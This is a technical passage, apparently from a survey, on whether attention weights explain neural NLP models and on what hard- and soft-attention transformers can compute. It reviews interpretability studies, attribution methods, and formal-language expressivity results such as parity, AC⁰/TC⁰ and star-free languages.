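Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, worked at the same time as Jain and Wallace but gave attention an easier test. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the states that enter the attention layer, not the original words. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer that combined words into sentences and a second that combined sentences into a document, and for these Serrano and Smith tested the second layer.

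Removing a state meant setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, although these models typically attend over ten or fewer sentences.

They then removed states one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision flipped. For comparison, they also removed states at random and in order of the gradient, which here measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. The attention order needed fewer removals than the random order. But in all 16 models that mixed context into the states before attending, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order were at least 1.6 times as numerous as the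 texts where it needed more. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts.

This counts against attention even if the gradient order is incorrect, because any smaller set of states that flips the decision is one the attention ranking failed to identify. Still, the test favours gradients in one respect. A gradient can distinguish a sentence that supports the decision from one that opposes it, but attention weights can't, because they are never negative. Removing a heavily attended sentence that points to another rating won't flip the decision, even if that sentence influenced the model. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance more loosely, as influence towards any class.

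The more context each state contained, the more states could be removed before the decision changed. With a recurrent network before a single attention layer, the decision often survived until most of the states were gone. It flipped much sooner when each state could draw only on its close neighbours, and sooner still when each state depended on one word. In that last case, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their averaging encoder, and it doesn't rely on correlations. Serrano and Smith did not test transformers and warned that self-attention might behave differently.

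### Why the kind of task matters

In September 2019, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues pointed out in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that most of the negative evidence came from classifying single texts. They compared such tasks with tasks on pairs of texts (language inference and question answering) and with translation. In one test they trained and ran the model with uniform attention weights, and in another they trained it normally and imposed uniform weights only afterwards. The table gives some of their results for recurrent models, as accuracy in percent, or as BLEU for translation.

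| Task | Normal score | Uniform throughout | Uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the score of a state depends only on that state, so the attention layer works like a gate, a component that scales each input up or down. In the other tasks, the score also depends on a second text or on the translation so far. They conclude that weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the model's reasoning. That goes too far, since a gate's weights can also show which inputs the model let through. But the distinction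 matters for the pointer reading. A model with a constant query searches every text for the same thing, while a model that takes a question as its query has to find different positions in the same text for different questions, which is much more like following a pointer.

The paper's equations also point to a simpler cause for the size of the drop. In the inference models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of states from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier gets no information about the second sentence, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. The experiment therefore shows that the weights carry information that has no other route to the output, but not that the most attended words are a good explanation of the answer.

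Jain and Wallace found some of their lowest correlations between attention and importance in question answering, but Vashishth and colleagues say that the two agree in such tasks. The findings are compatible because the studies used different measures. Vashishth and colleagues found that, in pair tasks, removing the most attended state had a substantially different effect from removing a random one. A model can depend heavily on its top weight even when the full rankings, which Jain and Wallace compared, agree poorly.

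They also shuffled the weights in 100 film reviews and 100 bAbI questions. The predictions were still correct for 84% of the reviews but only 24% of the questions.

They then turned to transformers, using a standard translation transformer and BERT, which reads text in both directions and which researchers often adapt for classification. Shuffling the attention weights in more and more layers substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. They attribute this to the query changing with each position, since each position weighs the others relative to itself.

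This is good evidence that transformers need their attention patterns, and it limits how far the LSTM results generalise. But shuffling several layers disrupts a model much more than shuffling one layer just before the output. Every later layer receives states unlike any it received in training, so a large drop is unsurprising and is weak evidence about whether a particular heatmap is right.

According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Bibal and colleagues argue in their 2022 survey that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of grammatical tasks such as identifying parts of speech, where earlier work had found BERT's attention reliable. Bibal and colleagues also complain in the survey that the research areas working on the question communicate too little with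 each other.

### What the attended states contain

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used mutual information instead of gradients and deletion. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took the most attended state from every text in a dataset, grouped these states into clusters, and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about the model's output. They repeated this for the second most attended states, the third, and so on. If states that receive more attention carry more information about the output, the estimates should fall steadily from the most attended states to the least.

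They scored the agreement with a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more importance to highly attended states. For an LSTM with the kind of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, the average was 0.92. Across all encoders, the average was 0.80 for this kind of attention and only 0.45 for dot-product attention. These models still had one attention layer and no self-attention, so the 0.45 isn't a measurement of transformers.

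Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On classification tasks, the adversaries kept their accuracy while attending to different states. $\tau$ fell by no more than 0.09, so the newly attended states were also informative about the output. This supports the suspicion that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries store information in the states they will attend to. More generally, researchers can train a model to put little attention on words that it still uses.

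For question answering and language inference, the method did not produce clearly different attention. This fits the results of Vashishth and colleagues, since in these tasks the weights have to carry information about the question or the second sentence. But the failure of one training method, reported in a single sentence, does not prove that no such adversary exists. Jain and Wallace, who searched separately for each text, did find altered weights for some questions.

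Mutual information also has limits as a measure of importance. It shows what information the states contain, but a model may not use that information. The estimates combine data from a whole dataset, so the heatmap for any particular text can be misleading even when $\tau$ is high.

### The problem of choosing a yardstick

All these studies need an independent measure of which inputs mattered to the model's output, and none has an agreed correct answer to check against. The more recent studies show how much the results depend on the measure chosen.

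Lopardo and colleagues derived exact or approximate formulas for some common measures in a simple transformer-like model. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer. With one head, its output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight and $c_t$ is what the final layer makes of the value at position $t$. This is the same form as in the LSTM classifiers, except that $c_t$ now comes from a single word and its position.

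The gradient for a word in this model has two parts, one from changing the word's value and one from changing its key, which shifts attention towards or away from the word. Both are proportional to $\alpha_t$, so gradients and attention should correlate to some extent for purely mathematical reasons. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

They also analysed LIME, a popular method that deletes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. A word's coefficient is then its importance. For long texts without repeated words, the coefficient is approximately

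$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha'_t c'_t\right),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $c'_t$ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a deleted word. If $c_t$ is zero, the attention on that word drops out of the formula, however large it is. LIME also gives negative coefficients, which attention can't. In an example from a sentiment model, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while LIME and the gradient-based measures disagreed.

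Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods such as LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. This is convincing for their model, because LIME approximately recovers the term $\alpha_t c_t$ that enters the sum, but anyone with access to the model could compute that term directly. Deep models are a harder case because they have no such simple sum. In a six-layer classifier, the researchers found a correlation of 0.67 between the absolute LIME coefficients and the average first-layer attention, but this result comes from a single review, which is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

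A more basic problem is that LIME and many similar methods give each word one number and assume that the numbers add up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a simplified transformer cannot work this way. An additive model has the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i).$$

If each occurrence of "perfect" adds 1.5 to a text's score, a text with three copies of the word and nothing else should score 3 more than a text with one. In a one-layer transformer, all three copies have the same value vector. Their attention weights sum to 1, so the head returns the same vector for three copies as for one, and the output doesn't change. The same argument applies to each layer of a deeper model. The only additive scores a transformer can reproduce are those that are constant or depend only on the first token.

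The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which tell a transformer where each token is. With them, the model could in principle distinguish one copy of "perfect" from three. It could also do so if every text began with a special token, because adding copies of "perfect" would then draw weight away from that token. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use positional information to undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained unmodified transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on generated texts in which each word contributed a fixed amount. When they repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while ordinary feed-forward networks learned the additive rule well.

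If a transformer doesn't add up contributions, then when a heatmap and LIME disagree, either or both may be wrong, because both assign a single number to each word. Leemann and colleagues propose two numbers instead, a value for the word's effect on its own and an importance for how strongly it competes with other words. Their formula is again a softmax-weighted average, but they fit both numbers to the model's outputs rather than reading them from its heads. In one film review, "the" has a positive value but such low importance that other words easily outweigh it. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random words, their method predicted the model's outputs with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor.

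Their results also show that an additive method can rank words well while giving poor estimates of how much each one contributes. On film reviews, they deleted words in each method's order of importance and scored the method, with lower scores being better. SHAP, an additive method that averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words, tied for the best average at 0.032. LIME scored 0.094 and plain gradients 0.537. Gradients, one of the two measures that Jain and Wallace compared attention with, ranked words badly here, although these models were transformers and Jain and Wallace used LSTMs.

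The other measure was leave-one-out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for judging relevance propagation. Relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the components of each layer, working back to the input. The paper shows that one recent version, AttnLRP, can give different results for the same function, depending on the order in which the network computes it. For example, if the network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by multiplying the first two numbers first, AttnLRP assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the third. If the network multiplies the last two first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 for every number in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

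In BERT, an older version called CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values. This helped most in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete many words in order of importance.

Leave-one-out also has a familiar weakness with redundant words. If a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", deleting either one alone may not change the prediction, so both appear unimportant. The method also depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. You et al. count this as a strength, which it is for finding out which words matter to the prediction. It is a drawback for the pointer reading, because two models could respond identically to every deletion and still fetch the information from different positions. Agreement or disagreement with leave-one-out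 therefore cannot settle whether a head follows a pointer.

### Many layers and many heads

In the LSTM classifiers, a large weight at least meant that the classifier had read that position. In a transformer, it means only that one head in one layer read that position. The residual stream also carries each position's own state past the attention layer, and later layers may not use what the head added.

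Transformers also have many more attention weights to choose from. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, the small GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 heatmaps for one text, and the larger Llama 3.2 model has 672. Someone who wants a single heatmap has to combine them. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can give very different explanations, even with one layer.

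The usual way to combine layers is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights along every path from the input to the final layer. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), its main assumption is that attention weights show the proportions in which the model mixes vectors from different positions. The version in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also accounts for the residual stream by giving half of each layer's weight to the position's own state. You et al. describe the method without this step.

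A toy example with one head per layer shows how much this matters. A text has three tokens, A, B and C, with C as the reading position. In the first layer, B gives 0.9 of its attention to A and 0.1 to itself, while C attends only to itself. In the second layer, C gives 0.8 of its attention to B and 0.2 to itself.

| Token | Attention weights only | Half for the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.18 |
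| B | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first version makes A by far the most important token, although C never attended to it directly. The second makes A the least important. The two versions use the same attention weights and differ only in how much of each vector they assume comes from the residual stream. The true share depends on the size and direction of the vectors, which neither version includes. Both also leave out the feed-forward layers.

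Recent comparisons have found that raw attention weights are a poor summary of a transformer. *In Transformer We Trust?* says that attention grows more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compared several attention-based measures and found raw weights the least faithful on every task, while measures that also used the value vectors did better.

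Other parts of a transformer can also compensate for attention that does little. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which these parts let a transformer with uniform attention learn the topics of texts almost as well as possible. Cui and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to a simple counting task, one in which attention depended on the content of the tokens and one in which it hardly did. We therefore can't infer what a transformer's attention is doing from the fact that it performs a task.

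For a language model, then, the claim worth testing is usually about what a particular head fetches and which later computation uses it. A single heatmap for the whole model can't support such a claim. Changing the attention is a better start, if one checks both that it changed and what effect the change had. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* does this in models that generate text. It first confirms that 16% to 24% of the attention has moved, then examines whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

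## What can a model compute if attention must select exactly?

The pointer reading is hard to assess partly because soft attention never selects exactly. Theorists often avoid this problem by studying models with hard attention. In these models, a head gives weight only to the position or positions with the highest attention score, so it is clear where the head reads. Theorists can then ask what a network can compute when every head selects exactly.

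These models are simplifications, but they have some connection to real transformers. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) cites studies of trained transformers in which attention often concentrated on one or a few positions.

### Three ways to handle a tie

Exact selection needs a rule for ties. Let $M_i$ be the set of visible positions that share the highest score at reading position $i$:

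$$M_i = \{\, j : s_{ij} = \max_m s_{im} \,\}.$$

The three standard rules assign these attention weights:

$$a_{ij}^{\text{left}} = \begin{cases} 1 & j = \min M_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad a_{ij}^{\text{right}} = \begin{cases} 1 & j = \max M_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad a_{ij}^{\text{avg}} = \begin{cases} 1/|M_i| & j \in M_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first two are versions of unique-hard attention. The third is average-hard attention, also called saturated attention. Suppose five positions have scores 1, 3, 0, 3 and 2, so positions 2 and 4 tie for the highest score.

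| Rule | Weights on positions 1 to 5 | What the head returns |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | $v_2$ |
| Rightmost | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | $v_4$ |
| Average-hard | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | $(v_2 + v_4)/2$ |
| Softmax, for comparison | 0.05, 0.39, 0.02, 0.39, 0.14 | a mixture of all five |

A unique-hard head always returns the value from one position, so it works like a pointer to one memory cell. An average-hard head does the same unless several positions tie for the highest attention score. In that case, it returns the mean of their values, which may not equal any of them.

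Averaging makes it possible to count. If a head gives every position the same score, all $n$ positions tie and each gets a weight of $1/n$. If the value is 1 at every "1" and 0 at every "0", the head returns 0.6 on the string 10110, which is the share of 1s, and the next layer can check whether this is more than half. A leftmost head with the same scores would return only the first bit. The average-hard head's output depends on the whole string, but its weights don't point to any particular position.

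Average-hard attention can also imitate unique-hard attention if the model has access to the position numbers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, does this by adding to each score a small amount that rises or falls with position. In the example, adding $j/5$ to the score of position $j$ gives 1.2, 3.4, 0.6, 3.8 and 3.0, so position 4 alone has the highest score. The added amount must be small compared with the gap between the highest score and the next lower one. Adding $j$ itself would give positions 4 and 5 the same score, 7.

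### A small program made of pointers

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, work through an example of what a model can compute with exact selection. Their model has two layers, each with one leftmost head, and decides whether a string is a palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions. The input is "abcca" followed by an end marker at position 6.

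In the first layer, each letter's position attends to its mirror image, so position 1 attends to position 5, position 2 to position 4, and so on. A position gets a mark if the two letters differ. Positions 2 and 4 get marks because one holds "b" and the other "c". The end marker attends to itself and also gets a mark, so there is always at least one for the next layer to select. In the second layer, every position attends to the leftmost mark. The end marker therefore attends to position 2, and the model rejects the string. For "abcba", the only mark is the end marker's own, so the model accepts.

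Unique-hard attention strictly limits what the final state can contain. Each head adds a copy of one earlier state, so after two layers with one head each, the state at the end marker contains at most four tokens. For "abcca", these are "b", "c" and two copies of the end marker.

But the choice of position also carries information. When the end marker attends to itself in the second layer, it fetches nothing new about the letters. The model can accept the string because the head would have attended to a different position if any letter had failed to match. Someone who looked only at the fetched contents would miss this, even though the head's weight is exactly 1.

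### Why pointers fail on parity

Theorists describe such abilities in terms of formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all palindromes. A model recognises a language if it correctly decides whether a string of any length belongs to it. The number of layers and heads stays fixed as the strings get longer.

Parity is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. A machine that reads one bit at a time can recognise it by storing only whether the count so far is even or odd. Hahn proved that no transformer with unique-hard attention can recognise parity.

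The proof works by fixing some input bits so that they determine where the model attends. For example, a head at the end of the string might score 0s higher than 1s and break ties to the left. If the first bit is fixed to 0, the head attends to it whatever the other bits are.

Hahn applies the same idea to every head in the first layer. For each head, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest score each could get with either symbol. Once a highly ranked position holds the symbol that gives it its highest score, the head can't select any position ranked below it. Every position has its own heads, so fixing a separate bit for each head would fix the whole string. Hahn therefore fixes bits that score highly for several heads at once, and uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing a small share of the bits is enough to make every first-layer head depend on only a bounded number of bits.

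After this step, each state produced by the first layer depends on only a few bits. The same argument can be repeated for each later layer, treating the previous layer's states as its input. After the last layer, the model's output depends on at most $c$ bits, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string, while, say, 90% of the bits are still free. A long enough string must therefore contain a free bit that has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong about one of the two strings.

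The argument works only for languages where a few fixed symbols can't determine the answer. For example, a unique-hard model can recognise strings containing only 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one. A single 0 rules the string out, so the model can ignore everything else.

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention. Changing one symbol before the end of a string of length $n$ changes the model's final state by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so on long strings the model cannot robustly give different predictions for even and odd counts. It could still compute parity, because even a tiny difference can put the output on the correct side of a threshold. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports later constructions in which soft attention computes parity if the numbers encoding positions grow fast enough.

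### Circuits that choose and circuits that count

Hao and colleagues found a more general limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each circuit takes inputs of a single length, so recognising a language requires a family of circuits, one for each length. AC⁰ is the class of languages recognised by families whose circuits have constant depth, a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length, and AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. Constant depth suits the comparison because a transformer uses the same number of layers for every text.

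Hao and colleagues proved that everything a unique-hard transformer can recognise is in AC⁰, even if the model has unlimited precision and arbitrary information about positions. Their proof relies on each head copying the state of the single position it selects. With $H$ heads, each layer combines a position's state with $H$ others, so after $k$ layers the state contains at most $(H+1)^k$ of the original tokens with their positions. For an input of length $n$, this information fits in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, and a small circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of so few bits. A small circuit can also select the position. It compares all pairs of scores in parallel, then uses one AND gate to check that a position scores at least as high as every other and another to check that no position further to the left has the same score.

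Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that neither parity nor majority (the strings with more 1s than 0s) is in AC⁰. Hao and colleagues' theorem therefore gives a second proof of Hahn's result and shows that models whose attention works as a pointer can't recognize majority either.

The proof does not extend to average-hard attention, because a head can average any subset of the positions, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the length of the text. The limit does not apply either, since an average-hard head can recognise majority by computing the share of 1s.

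Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, proved that average-hard transformers stay within TC⁰ under two assumptions. TC⁰ is defined like AC⁰, except that its circuits may also use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. The first assumption is that the model's numbers are floating-point numbers, which the paper defines as fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. The second is that the functions inside the model lengthen the numbers they process by at most a constant factor. Each state then fits into about $\log n$ bits, as in the unique-hard case. TC⁰ contains parity, so this limit does not rule parity out.

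What the model can compute depends heavily on which numbers it can use. If it can use any fraction, a single averaging head is enough to recognise every formal language. Encode a 1 at position $i$ as one divided by the $i$-th prime number, and a 0 as zero. The string 101 becomes 1/2, 0 and 1/5, which add up to 7/10. Since 10 is 2 × 5, the denominator shows that the first and third bits were 1s. (The head also divides the sum by the length, but the idea is the same.) One number now contains the entire string, and the next function can return whatever answer the language requires. Merrill and colleagues consider this construction unrealistic and use it to argue for restricting the numbers. The head also attends to every position equally, so its weights don't work as a pointer at all.

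They also tested whether transformers learn the counting solution in training. One-layer transformers trained on strings with an average length of about 50 learned majority and also handled strings averaging up to 250. The version with no position information generalised best. So real transformers can learn at least this one task that is beyond a network of pointers.

### What masking alone can express

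The AC⁰ result is an upper limit and doesn't establish which languages within that limit a model can recognize. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) identifies the exact class for models with unique-hard heads and no position information, where each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself.

A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement ("all strings except these"), without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are the nonempty strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The strings aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on do not, because recognising them requires telling even lengths from odd ones.

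Linear temporal logic, which treats positions in a string as moments in time, can describe the same languages. Its most useful operator here is "since". The statement "b since #" is true at a position if there was a # earlier and every symbol after it has been a b. A rightmost head can check this in one step by attending to the most recent symbol that isn't b. The statement is true if that symbol is #, and false if it is anything else or if there is no such symbol. Yang and colleagues show that such steps are enough to express every star-free language, and that models of this kind can express nothing more.

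Letting a position attend to itself, as standard transformers do, reduces what Yang and colleagues' model can compute, because the model can no longer tell one a from two in a row. Adding position information lets it compute more. With suitable wave-like position codes, the model can tell whether the last position is even, so it can recognise even-length strings of a's. It still can't recognise parity, which requires telling whether the number of 1s is even or odd when they may appear anywhere in the string.

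### Why the direction of ties matters

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a lookup in a list that changes. The input alternates letters and numbers, as in a3b2b1a2c1a1c3. At each number, the task is to look at the letter just before it and output the number that followed that letter's previous occurrence. At the 1 after the last "a", the right answer is 2, because the previous "a" was followed by 2.

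Each number first attends to the letter just before it. A second head then attends from the current number to earlier numbers that follow the same letter. In pointer terms, the letter is the address and the number is the payload. Two earlier numbers follow the letter "a", the 3 at the start and the 2 in the middle. A rightmost head correctly selects the 2, while a leftmost head selects the outdated 3. An average-hard head averages the two.

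In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed that the choice between attending to the leftmost and the rightmost match affects what a model can compute. They studied models with a fixed number of bits for every value, no position information, and heads that attend only to earlier positions. In these models, rightmost heads can do everything that leftmost heads can. To find the leftmost match, a model first computes at every position whether there was a match before it, then attends to the match that has none before it.

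Leftmost heads can't do everything rightmost heads can. The simplest example is reading the symbol just before the current one. A rightmost head can do this by giving all earlier positions the same score, since it breaks ties in favor of the nearest. A leftmost head would need the nearest position to be the only one with the top score from every reading position, which can't happen.

The reason is that when a model can only look backwards, a position can record that it is the first match, because nothing later will change this, but not that it is the latest, because another match may follow. A rightmost head doesn't need a record of which match is latest, because its tie-breaking rule selects that match directly.

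Rightmost models therefore recognise all star-free languages, while leftmost models recognise only the languages that temporal logic can describe with a single operator, "at some earlier point". For example, a leftmost model that outputs its answer at an end marker after the string can detect whether the string began with "a", but not whether it ended with "a".

In the same setting, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* that soft attention corresponds to exactly this weaker logic. Soft attention therefore matches leftmost rather than rightmost selection, and Jerad and colleagues point out that average-hard attention does too.

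This seems to contradict the earlier result that averaging is more powerful than selecting. The two results make different assumptions about precision:

| Attention | Assumptions | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | Unlimited precision, any position information | At most AC⁰ |
| Average-hard | Floating-point numbers of about $\log n$ bits | Some languages outside AC⁰, at most TC⁰ |
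| Rightmost | Fixed precision, no position information | Exactly the star-free languages |
| Leftmost, average-hard or soft | Fixed precision, no position information | Exactly the languages of past-only temporal logic |

Averaging helps only if the model can store the result. With a fixed number of bits, an average can take only finitely many values, so it can't keep track of a count that grows with the text. The recipe for breaking ties by position also fails, because the additions that separate neighbouring positions become too small to represent.

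Jerad and colleagues suggest that this explains why transformers struggle with a task from a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. In the task, a text contains "write" and "read" instructions, and each read must return the symbol from the most recent write. The difficulty may be that soft attention can't single out that write. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the theorem covers models without position information and practical language models usually have some. Jerad and colleagues note that some position schemes favour recent tokens, which helps soft attention approximate the rightmost rule. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) describes another remedy, letting some heads see only the last few positions. A soft head that can see only the previous position has to give it all the weight.

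Reading from a computer's memory requires finding the latest match. If a program stores 3 at an address and then stores 2 there, the next read should return 2. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses rightmost attention for this, after finding that average-hard attention handles the first match easily but not the latest one. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) allows a head to attend only to the most recent position whose address matches exactly. If such a model may write out intermediate steps, it can simulate a word-RAM, a standard theoretical model of a computer with addressable memory. The model writes tokens that record each change to the memory and registers, and later steps look up these records. So the limits on a single pass through the layers do not apply to a model that can write intermediate steps and look them up later.

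### From possible models to trained heads

A theorem that transformers can recognise a language means that some setting of the weights does so, and the proof usually constructs one by hand. It doesn't show that training would find that setting, or that a trained model which recognises the language works the same way. Jerad and colleagues don't study learning, and they consider unique-hard models infeasible to train in practice because the selection is discrete. Graves and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their blurry reads.

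Impossibility theorems apply more widely because they cover every setting of the weights, including any that training could find. Some also apply to soft attention. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) analyses rightmost models because they can express everything that fixed-precision soft attention can, so any limit on rightmost models also holds for fixed-precision soft attention. Some evidence suggests that these theoretical classes matter in practice. According to Jerad and colleagues, Li and Cotterell found that trained transformers succeeded and failed on formal languages largely as their theorem predicts. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity, even though soft attention can compute it in principle.

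We learn little about what a model's heads do from knowing which language it recognises. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem with a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers. They show that any of these programs can be rewritten so that the attention scores depend only on the candidate position and not on the reading position, although the program may become exponentially longer. The rewritten program recognises the same language but no longer matches a query against keys, which is what makes attention resemble following a pointer.

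Exact selection also guarantees only the first of the four conditions for a pointer, that the weight falls on a definite position. In the palindrome model, the second head puts all its weight on position 2, where the input has the letter "b". It uses the mismatch mark and the position number that the first layer put there. A heatmap of that head would show a single bright square on "b", so a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model looked up the letter.

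## When does soft attention select as sharply as hard attention?

A soft head can't put all its weight on one of several positions, but it can come close enough that the difference doesn't matter. How close it comes depends on the number of positions as well as the scores. In the toy example with "Ann", "Bob" and "she", Ann's score was 2 above Bob's, and Ann got 87% of the weight. If the text had 1,000 positions and all the others scored 2 below Ann, she would get less than 1%.

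### How large the gap has to be

Suppose a head can see $n$ positions, and one of them scores exactly $g$ higher than all the others. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves softmax unchanged, so we can set the top score to 0 and the rest to $-g$. The top position then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax total and each of the others contributes $e^{-g}$. Its weight is

$$a_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g}} .$$

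| Positions | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

With a gap of 10, the head works almost like a pointer on 1,000 positions, but on 100,000 it gives more than 80% of its weight to the wrong positions, because their tiny individual weights add up.

In a real head, the lower scores differ. If $g is the gap between the highest score and the next lower one, the formula gives the minimum weight that a single top position can have. If $g$ is instead the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the formula gives the maximum. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) derives bounds of this form.

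Solving for the gap that gives the top position a weight of $w$, we get

$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w} .$$

For a weight of 0.9, the score gap has to be 9.1 with 1,000 positions and 13.7 with 100,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3. The required gap grows slowly, but a head whose gap stays fixed still puts less weight on the top position as the text gets longer.

### Looking up a numbered position

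The formula assumes that all the other positions are equally close competitors. A head needs a much smaller gap if the scores keep falling with distance from the target. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, analyse a case of this kind, which they call table lookup. The head has to read from position $t$, and position $j$ gets the score

$$s_j = g\,(2tj - j^2) .$$

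A head can compute this with the query $(gt, g)$ and the keys $(2j, -j^2)$, leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Subtracting $-gt^2$ from the scores changes nothing in this pattern, and neither does adding it, so we can write them as $-g(j-t)^2$. The score peaks at $t$, is $g$ lower one step away, $4g$ lower two steps away, and so on. For $t = 3$ and five positions, the weights are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
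|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $g = 1$ | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Weight, $g = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Weight, $g = 5$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These weights would hardly change if the text had a million positions, because distant positions score far too low to matter. The drawback is that the keys contain $j^2$, which reaches a trillion at position one million.

Now suppose that the value at each position is the position's number. The head returns exactly 3 with both $g = 5$ and $g = 1$, because the errors from positions 2 and 4 cancel, as do those from 1 and 5. At the edge of the text the errors don't cancel, so for $t = 1$ the head returns 1.29 with $g = 1$ and 1.007 with $g = 5$. Yang and colleagues prove that the error is at most $1.5e^{-g}$ when $g$ is at least 1.

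A blurred pattern can therefore return exactly the right value. But equal weights on all five positions would also return 3, so the right value doesn't show that the head selected position 3. The cancellation also depends on what the positions store. If they hold five unrelated words, the head with $g = 1$ returns a mixture in which 44% comes from the wrong words.

Yang and colleagues use table lookup to count. Suppose six of the first ten symbols are 1s. One head averages over the ten positions and gets 0.6. The next head combines this share with 1/10 to produce scores that peak at position 6, and it returns the number 6. This second head selects position 6 sharply, but the model uses that position only because the number 6 is stored there, and the symbol at that position is irrelevant.

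### The effect of one symbol in a long text

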